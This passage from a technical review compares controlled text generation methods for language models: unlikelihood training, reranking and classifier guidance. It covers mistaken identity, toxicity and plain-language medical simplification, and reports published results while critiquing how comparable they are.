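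### Mistaken identity

Shuster and colleagues got the opposite result for unlikelihood training. They fine-tuned a 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot on conversations from a fantasy role-playing game and measured how often it took on its partner's identity. For each method, people held 100 conversations with the chatbot, marked the faults in each reply and rated how engaging it was from 1 to 5. The classifier's figures come from a separate set of test conversations.

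| Method | In character, by classifier | Mistaken identity, by people | Conversations with a mistake | Engagingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 87.6% | 6.45% | 35.1% | 4.04 |
| Reranker | 92.1% | 5.56% | 34.7% | 4.14 |
| PACER | 92.8% | 4.27% | 33.7% | 3.96 |
| Unlikelihood, worst token only | 87.5% | 7.13% | 39.4% | 3.87 |
| Unlikelihood, all flagged tokens | 88.1% | 10.51% | 43.0% | 3.87 |
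| Human players | 92.7% | 1.34% | 5% | – |

Many of these differences are small. If each conversation contained about eight of the chatbot's replies, the percentages in the third column have standard errors of around one point. The reranker's improvement is then well within the noise, and PACER's is borderline. Only the increase for the unlikelihood model that penalised all flagged tokens is clearly larger than the noise. With PACER or the reranker, about a third of conversations contained a mistake, much as before.

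The baseline could read only the last 128 tokens, so its character description dropped out of the context as a conversation went on. With 1,024 tokens, the methods ranked differently, and people found mistaken identity in 7.35% of replies from the baseline, 7.13% with PACER and 4.81% with the reranker. The evidence therefore supports reranking in general more than it supports PACER.

Reranking worked best with a better generator, which gave the reranker better candidates to choose from. Shuster and colleagues also modified BlenderBot so that it read the character information a second time before producing each token. This change alone reduced mistaken identity to 4.82%, and adding the reranker reduced it to 2.23%, the lowest rate of any model they tested.

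When Shuster and colleagues reranked more varied replies, from top-p sampling instead of beam search, the classifier's score on the validation set rose from 93.0% to 97.1%, well above the 92.8% for replies written by people. But in live conversations, mistaken identity rose from 5.56% to 8.68% and engagingness fell from 4.14 to 3.83. With more variety, the reranker probably had more chances to pick a reply that the classifier misjudged, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments with large numbers of samples. Some sampled replies didn't address anyone in the conversation. Sampling may also have produced worse replies even before reranking, but nobody rated sampled replies without reranking.

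### Why the results disagree

For negative examples, Adolphs and colleagues started from replies that people had labelled, while Shuster and colleagues used one classifier to check the model's own replies and another to find the tokens to penalise. The classifier labels were unreliable. The classifier in the table flagged 12.4% of the baseline's replies as out of character, but people found mistaken identity in only 6.45%. If those rates carried over to training, about half of the penalised replies were fine, even assuming the classifier caught every real mistake. In one case, it attributed a gardener's greeting, "Why hello there, your majesty!", to the king, and penalising that reply would train the model against an appropriate greeting.

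Classifier labels can't be the whole explanation, because other methods have used them successfully. CRINGE improved when a classifier labelled its later rounds. DisCup, Zhang and Song's method, uses a discriminator to choose which tokens to penalise. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2025) retested DisCup on neutral prompts and found that 92.2% of its texts had the intended sentiment, close to the original 94.3%. But sentiment is easier to recognise than a character's identity, and both DisCup and CRINGE raise the probability of alternatives as well as lowering that of rejected tokens.

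The lack of an alternative may have mattered more. Shuster and colleagues suspect that the penalty left too many other tokens that led to the same mistake. For example, a model playing a guest that can't write "I am your thief" can still write "I came to rob you". Their model also had no new good examples to learn from, because the baseline had already trained on the same role-playing conversations. In the toxicity test, the unlikelihood model was penalized for bad replies and also trained on new good ones.

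Reranking also suited some tasks better than others. About 40% of the baseline's replies to toxic prompts were unsafe, and the beam often contained no safe alternative. Mistaken identity affected only about 6% of replies, so most beams should have contained a reply in character. A reranker can only choose among existing candidates, so fixing an error they all share requires a change to the generator or its token probabilities.

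Finally, people rated the unlikelihood models trained for identity, but only automatic scorers rated those trained for safety and contradiction. By the classifier's measure, unlikelihood training had almost no effect on identity, while people found a clear increase in mistakes when it penalised all flagged tokens. People might also have rated fewer replies safe than the automatic scorer's 86.7%. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

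### Scores from different papers

Scores from different papers aren't comparable, so we can't settle such questions by lining them up. Lorandi and Belz reran 12 systems for controlling sentiment, topic or keywords on the same prompts, and scored sentiment and topic with the same three classifiers. Of the eight new scores they could match with published ones, five were lower and three were higher, and the correlation between old and new scores was only 0.31.

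Much of this comes from DExperts, which fell from 95.4% to 50.5% on sentiment, the score expected of a system that ignores the requested sentiment. Zhong and colleagues had independently measured 94.7% for it, so the rerun may not have applied the steering properly. Without DExperts, the correlation across the remaining seven pairs is about 0.74, which is still too weak to rank systems that are a few points apart.

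Which system scores higher can also depend on the classifier. Three classifiers judged that GeDi's texts had the right sentiment 95.0%, 97.6% and 81.0% of the time. A fine-tuned system called Prior CTG scored between 92% and 93% with all three, so GeDi did better with the first two classifiers and 11 points worse with the third.

Combining several labels adds another source of confusion. When Lorandi and Belz asked Llama 2 70B for texts with a given sentiment and topic, 87.6% had the right sentiment and 55.7% had the right topic. Papers often report the average of such scores, here 71.6%, but only 48.4% of the texts got both right.

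Fluency scores have similar problems. Lorandi and Belz compared perplexity with a measure called SLOR, which corrects for rare words:

SLOR = (log P(text) − Σ log P(token without context)) / number of tokens

A rare word like *hematoma* lowers both log-probabilities used in SLOR, so it has little effect on the score. Higher SLOR scores are better. Perplexity and SLOR ranked the specialised sentiment systems in nearly the same order. But Falcon 40B, a general-purpose model given a simple prompt, had one of the worst perplexities, at 1,911, and one of the better SLOR scores.

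Toxicity scores are also hard to compare across papers because Perspective's developers update it over time. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, therefore reran the older methods instead of copying their scores. They used GPT-2 Large to generate three continuations for each of 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, at a temperature of 0.1. At least one continuation was toxic for 63.9% of prompts without steering, 56.2% with DExperts and 25.0% with GeDi. DExperts had done better than GeDi in Liu and colleagues' tests, which used harmless prompts and ordinary sampling. The low temperature may explain the reversal. When the generator almost always takes its top token, guidance has to be strong enough to replace that token, and GeDi's usual guidance strength is much higher than DExperts'.

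Some recent tables still mix scores from different tests. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) lists a toxicity rate of 21.7% and a perplexity of 60.03 for GeDi, which match Liu and colleagues' figures from 2021. In the same table, FUDGE has a lower average maximum toxicity than unsteered GPT-2 (0.302 against 0.385) but produces toxic continuations for more prompts (37.1% against 25.4%). The two measures can differ in this way on the same texts, but the combination is odd enough to suggest that the two rows come from different set-ups.

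### Tests on newer models

A literature search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that compares guidance, unlikelihood training and reranking on language models. The closest recent study, *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025), compares a training penalty with guidance, but not with reranking. It estimates which training tokens contribute most to toxic output and penalises about 2% of all tokens. Unlike the unlikelihood loss, its penalty doesn't weaken as a token becomes rare.

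They trained several small models from scratch on a billion tokens of web text. The table shows results for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 design, with 25 continuations per prompt. The last column shows accuracy at predicting the final word of a passage.

| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Final-word accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 59.3% | 50.7% |
| DPO | 47.8% | 52.7% |
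| Reward-Augmented Decoding | 13.8% | 51.8% |
| Training penalty | 8.5% | 44.5% |
| Penalty and Reward-Augmented Decoding | 2.8% | 44.9% |

The penalty reduced toxicity more than guidance did, but it worsened the model's perplexity from 17.8 to 23.0. Applying the penalty later, during fine-tuning, barely harmed fluency and still cut the toxicity rate by a factor of about 4 to 8. Combining the penalty with guidance worked better than either alone, so developers who can train the model can use both.

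Coalson and colleagues also used the same classifier, Detoxify, to select the examples of toxic text that guided the penalty and to score the results. For another 1-billion-parameter model, Pythia, Detoxify detected toxic continuations for 6.5% of prompts with the penalty and 13.8% with guidance. The penalty had a much smaller relative advantage, 23.0% against 27.8%, under a classifier trained to detect subtler toxicity, such as stereotypes.

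Saglam and Kalogerias included a 2025 model, Qwen3-4B, but compared only methods that act at generation time. Their method repeatedly adjusts the numerical representation of the prompt until Perspective no longer rates the continuation as toxic. With GPT-2 Large, 0.3% of prompts still led to toxic continuations, compared with 4.6% for Reward-Augmented Decoding at its strongest setting. Perspective also scored the results, so a low rate was expected, but the method still did better at similar perplexity when Detoxify scored them instead. With Llama 3.1 8B, each adjustment generates and scores 17 continuations. Returning the least toxic of them would have been a natural comparison, but the study has no reranking baseline.

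## Direct comparisons on plain-language rewriting

Rewriting technical text in plain language is a better task for comparing these methods than toxicity or mistaken identity. The words to avoid are mostly jargon, so a program can list them in advance, and a formula can score how hard the result is to read. Anyone can also compare the result with the source text to check whether it keeps the meaning.

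Most of the medical experiments use reviews of medical evidence from an organisation called Cochrane. Each review has a technical abstract and a plain-language summary, both for the same evidence. Devaraj and colleagues extracted 4,459 pairs of matching passages from them. The usual score is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which estimates how many years of US schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

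The formula uses only word and sentence length, so familiar and obscure words of the same length score the same. The average abstract scores at grade 14.4 and the average plain-language summary at 12.9, a small gap for texts that read very differently.

### Learning which words are jargon

To get their list of rejected words, Devaraj and colleagues trained a simple classifier, a logistic regression on word counts, to tell abstracts from plain-language summaries. It was right 92.7% of the time. The classifier has one weight per token, which is positive for tokens typical of summaries and negative for tokens typical of abstracts. *People* has a weight of 4.7, while *CI*, short for "confidence interval", has −5.0. Every token with a negative weight w becomes a negative candidate, and a softmax over the sizes of these weights sets its share of the penalty:

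penalty weight of c = exp(|w of c| / T) / Σ exp(|w of j| / T), summed over all negative candidates j

With the temperature T at 2, the setting they chose, *CI* gets 2.3 times the penalty of *bias*, which has a weight of −3.3.

The tokens with the largest penalties include *0*, *%*, *CI*, *95* and *significant*, which come from statistics rather than medicine. A word like *hematoma* probably appears in too few reviews to help the classifier much. The penalty therefore trains the generator to leave out numbers more than to replace medical terms. The generator, BART, is a 2019 model that reads one text and writes another. With the penalty, BART's summaries shrank from 228 tokens to 164, compared with 255 for the human ones.

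With the penalty, the reading grade fell from 13.4 to 12.0. Sentences also became about four tokens shorter, which could account for most of that drop under the reading-grade formula. Devaraj and colleagues also measured technical language with a model trained on scientific papers. This measure separates abstracts from summaries better than the reading grade does, and the penalty made no difference to it.

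With the unlikelihood penalty, 49% of the four-word sequences in BART's summaries were copied from the abstract, down from 79% without it. The figure for human summaries was 14%. Stronger penalties made the summaries shorter and easier to read, but also less complete, with more invented facts, repetition and misspellings. Most of the misspelled words were names of medicines and diseases, such as "necrotise enterulitis". These names usually span several tokens, so penalizing one token may lead the model to finish the name incorrectly.

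### Unlikelihood training and reranking on the same abstracts

Flores and colleagues tested a readability penalty during training and a reranker on the same data, separately and together. The penalty weights each word by its Flesch-Kincaid grade, which for a single word depends only on the number of syllables. By the standard formula, *hematoma* scores 32.0, *fracture* 8.4 and *bruise* −3.4. But the familiar word *hospital* scores 20.2, while the medical term *stent* scores the same as *bruise*.

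A second penalty targets invented facts. At each position in training, the program checks whether the model's top token appears in the source or the human summary. If it appears in neither and a separate tool identifies it as an entity, such as a name or a date, the loss penalises it.

The reranker works during beam search. At regular intervals, it gives each partial text a readability score, which runs from 0 at grade 20 to 1 at grade 4, and a consistency score. The consistency score comes from BERTScore, which compares the meanings of the words in two texts, and runs from 0 at a BERTScore of 0.60 to 1 at 1.00. The program combines them as

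score = (2 × readability × consistency / (readability + consistency))²

A partial text at a grade 10 reading level with a BERTScore of 0.86 scores 0.625 for readability, 0.65 for consistency and 0.41 overall. One at grade 6 with a BERTScore of 0.76 scores 0.875 for readability, 0.40 for consistency and 0.30 overall, so the search ranks the harder but more faithful text higher. Any partial text that names an entity missing from the source scores zero. Reranking every 20 steps instead of every 5 barely changed the results and saved about 6% of the time.

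The table shows the results on Cochrane abstracts. GPT-4 checked 50 summaries per method for factual inconsistencies.

| Method | Reading grade | BERTScore | Inconsistent summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, fine-tuned | 12.19 | 0.871 | 10 of 50 |
| Devaraj and colleagues' penalty | 11.02 | 0.873 | 15 of 50 |
| Entity penalty alone | 11.86 | 0.870 | 16 of 50 |
| Readability penalty alone | 8.74 | 0.863 | 41 of 50 |
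| Both penalties | 8.00 | 0.862 | 27 of 50 |
| Reranking | 8.63 | 0.873 | 20 of 50 |
| Both penalties and reranking | 7.54 | 0.866 | 38 of 50 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 9.97 | 0.870 | – |

Every method that lowered the reading grade also produced more inconsistent summaries than the baseline. Reranking produced seven fewer inconsistent summaries than the two penalties, but with 50 summaries each, that difference could easily be chance. Combining everything lowered the grade by less than half a point compared with the penalties alone, and 11 more summaries were inconsistent. Adding the entity penalty to the readability penalty was clearly worthwhile, since it cut inconsistent summaries from 41 to 27 and also lowered the grade.

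The baseline made few mistakes partly because it copied from the source. About 53% of its four-word sequences were copied, compared with 16% for unlikelihood training and 10% for reranking. Copied sentences are hard to read but rarely wrong, whereas rewording can introduce errors.

BERTScore missed nearly all of these errors. It was slightly higher with reranking than for the baseline, even though reranking produced twice as many inconsistent summaries. The reranker relied on BERTScore to keep the facts accurate, so it was unlikely to catch these errors.

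GPT-4 was also a strict judge. It faulted one summary for changing "self concocted" herbal prescriptions to "self-treatments", and it listed missing details among its reasons. A judge this strict could also penalize good explanations. For example, one of Flores and colleagues' summaries explained that participants in "blinded" studies didn't know which group they were in, which helps a patient but isn't in the source.

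The trade-off was much weaker on the other two datasets. On hospital radiology reports, which doctors had simplified, GPT-4 found 19 of 50 outputs inconsistent for both the baseline and unlikelihood training, and 21 for reranking. These reports already had short sentences, so the grade fell only from 3.28 to 3.00 with unlikelihood training and 3.11 with reranking. On single sentences from medical reference texts, unlikelihood training lowered the grade from 10.18 to 8.47 and the number of inconsistent outputs from 28 to 23. Reranking lowered them to 8.27 and 26. Combining the two methods still produced more errors than either alone on each dataset.

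### What readers preferred

People then compared 30 of the Cochrane summaries from each method with the baseline's. They found the unlikelihood model's summary more readable 43% of the time, the reranker's 27% of the time, and GPT-4's, with the prompt "Simplify this text:", 93% of the time.

The raters often disagreed. Flores and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa was 0.24 for reranking, 0.19 for GPT-4 and 0.004 for unlikelihood training, so the ratings can't show which of the two steering methods produces text that reads better. GPT-4's lead is too large to dismiss because of this disagreement.

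Readers liked GPT-4's summaries far more than the unlikelihood model's, even though GPT-4's were almost two grades harder. This is evidence against relying on the reading grade. Flores and colleagues think readers preferred GPT-4 mainly because it left out minor details, which a formula based on word and sentence length can't measure. They didn't check GPT-4's summaries for inconsistencies, so its accuracy on this task is unknown.

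### Guidance against reranking

Neither of these studies tried classifier guidance. August, Reinecke and Smith (2022), in *Generating Scientific Definitions with Controllable Complexity*, compared it with reranking on a related task, writing simple or complex definitions of scientific terms. Their generator was also BART, fine-tuned on definitions from medical websites and Wikipedia. They trained every method's scorers on the same two kinds of text, journal abstracts and science news.

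For reranking, BART generated 100 candidate definitions per term, and a classifier selected the ten most like science news or the ten most like journal text. The version that people rated used a linear classifier with five simple features, such as sentence length and the share of words outside the 1,000 most common in English. Two annotators, who didn't know which method had produced each definition, rated 100 definitions per method on scales from 1 to 4.

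| Method | Fluency | Relevance | Factual error, at least one annotator | Factual error, both annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranking | 3.71 | 3.51 | 38% | 16% |
| GeDi | 3.20 | 2.86 | 52% | 33% |
| DExperts | 2.33 | 2.80 | 86% | 67% |

For a simple definition of distributed computing, DExperts produced "An Internet-driven by-computing that portion of different computers from start to finish". Text this garbled can hardly be accurate, so some of the factual errors are failures of fluency. The steering strengths may have been too high for the task. August and colleagues used an α of 2 for DExperts, as in its original experiments, and a strength of 30 for GeDi. Annotators didn't rate unsteered definitions, so the results don't show whether reranking added or removed errors.

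It is less clear that reranking controlled complexity. More than 200 online participants rated how complicated the definitions were and how hard they were to understand. DExperts' simple and complex definitions differed most, the reranker's differed in the intended direction, and GeDi's in the opposite direction, but no difference was statistically significant. Agreement among participants was again low, at 0.14 on a scale where 1 is perfect. August and colleagues weren't surprised, because how hard a definition seems depends on what the reader already knows.

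Guidance did better in *Target-Level Sentence Simplification as Controlled Paraphrasing* (Kew and Ebling, 2022). Kew and Ebling used FUDGE to steer a BART model that could already paraphrase, and tuned the guidance strength for each target level. FUDGE's classifiers need only examples of hard and easy text, not matched pairs. For comparison, they fine-tuned another BART model on 4,469 matched pairs. The test sentences came from news articles that professionals had rewritten for four school levels. The table shows average reading grades.

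| Target level | Human rewrite | Unsteered paraphrase | FUDGE | Fine-tuned on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (hardest) | 7.97 | 9.15 | 8.81 | 9.36 |
| 2 | 6.41 | 9.12 | 7.42 | 8.88 |
| 3 | 4.91 | 9.09 | 6.44 | 6.65 |
| 4 (easiest) | 3.40 | 9.41 | 4.60 | 5.09 |

FUDGE came closer than fine-tuning to the reading grade of the human rewrites at every level. It also scored higher at the first three levels on SARI, which compares the words a system adds, keeps and deletes with those in human rewrites. At the easiest level, fine-tuning scored higher, 43.2 to 37.0. FUDGE split sentences more often than the human writers did at that level, and its output was about as long as the source, while the human rewrites were 15% shorter. Kew and Ebling warn that some of the text FUDGE added may be repeated or invented, which could be dangerous in medical or legal documents. They used only automatic measures,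 so they don't know how common this problem is.

### Banning difficult words

The bluntest way to control vocabulary is to forbid every word that is too hard. *Lexical Complexity Controlled Sentence Generation* (Nie, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tested this with BART. The model had to write a sentence that contained given keywords and otherwise used only words from chosen levels of the CEFR, a European scale for language learners that runs from A1 to C2. The paper's "controlled decoding" sets the probability of every disallowed word to zero, without a classifier. This is like guidance with unlimited strength and no prediction of how the sentence will end.

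Their reranker picked the candidate that best matched the requested levels. Another method put the levels in the model's input during training. Nie and colleagues' own method also added a learned vector for each word's level to the word's usual vector. Three linguistics postgraduates rated fluency from 0 to 5. These are the results for English:

| Method | Words at allowed levels | Keywords used | Perplexity | Fluency |
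|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 95.3% | 97.5% | 33.1 | – |
| Word ban | 99.3% | 89.7% | 223.4 | 2.40 |
| Reranking | 96.1% | 98.5% | 34.2 | 3.39 |
| Levels in the input | 97.8% | 96.6% | 39.7 | 3.25 |
| Levels in the word vectors | 99.1% | 98.7% | 28.5 | 3.82 |

The ban kept almost every word within the allowed levels but ruined the sentences, much as banning the letter "e" did in Rohatgi and colleagues' story test. Reranking kept the text fluent but improved the vocabulary score by less than a point, presumably because the candidates used similar words. Adding levels to the word vectors produced the most fluent sentences, and its vocabulary score was within 0.2 points of the ban's. However, this method requires access to the model's weights and a list of each word's level.

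### What prompting has replaced

By 2025, most researchers working on simplification were using prompting. *Findings of the TSAR 2025 Shared Task on Readability-Controlled Text Simplification* (Alva-Manchego, Stodden and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to rewrite English passages at CEFR level A2 or B1. Of the 48 entries from 20 teams, 28 relied mainly on prompting and four on fine-tuning a large model. The paper's breakdown of methods has no category for classifier guidance or unlikelihood training.

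Several teams still used reranking. The winning team prompted six language models, including GPT-5, with four kinds of prompt, then chose among the results by predicted CEFR level and by how well each preserved the source's meaning. Another team had a language model pick the best of seven models' outputs, and *UoL-UPF at TSAR 2025 Shared Task* (2025) also describes generating many versions and filtering them by level. Other teams told the model which level its draft had reached and asked it to try again. Alva-Manchego and colleagues conclude that controlling the reading level reliably often takes several such rounds.

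They also found that the best systems had nearly reached the maximum scores on the automatic measures. According to the official CEFR classifier, some entries matched the target level almost perfectly, while the reference versions written by experienced teachers missed it by an average of 0.6 of a level. The systems that scored better than the teachers have probably learned something about the classifier as well as about plain English.

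*Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (Condrey, 2026) describes the system with the highest SARI score, 47.43, among those that rewrote single sentences of Cochrane text in a 2026 competition. The system prompted Claude Sonnet 4 for five versions of each sentence and picked one with a hand-written formula, which gives 40% of its weight to keeping the source's words, 25% to a suitable length, 20% to shorter words and 15% to words common in Cochrane's own summaries. The output had a reading grade of 10.19, making it harder to read than the 7.54 that Flores and colleagues reached, but Condrey preferred cautious edits because oversimplified medical text can cause harm. Condrey doesn't report a score for a single version without reranking, so the formula's contribution is unclear.

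A list of jargon seems to add little to a good prompt. A study in the *Proceedings of the Fourth Workshop on Text Simplification, Accessibility and Readability* (2025) found that pointing out the jargon in medical text didn't consistently improve a model's rewriting, and human raters found that simple prompts could work just as well. *ReLay* (2026) cites evidence that model-written health summaries are at least as readable and informative as human-written ones in some settings.

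Guidance can still be useful even when prompting is available. It did much better than prompting alone in Jin and colleagues' small study of beginner Japanese, where the text had to meet a much stricter limit on vocabulary than a patient leaflet does.

Factual accuracy remains a problem for prompted models. The 2026 competition had a separate task for finding sentences that a model had added without support from the source, or that had other faults such as repetition. Condrey trained a classifier for this task on 350,000 examples. It scored 0.81 on F1, which balances missed errors against false alarms, at detecting whether a document contained any such sentence. The best team scored 0.82. A reranker could use such a classifier in place of BERTScore, but at this accuracy it would still miss some errors.
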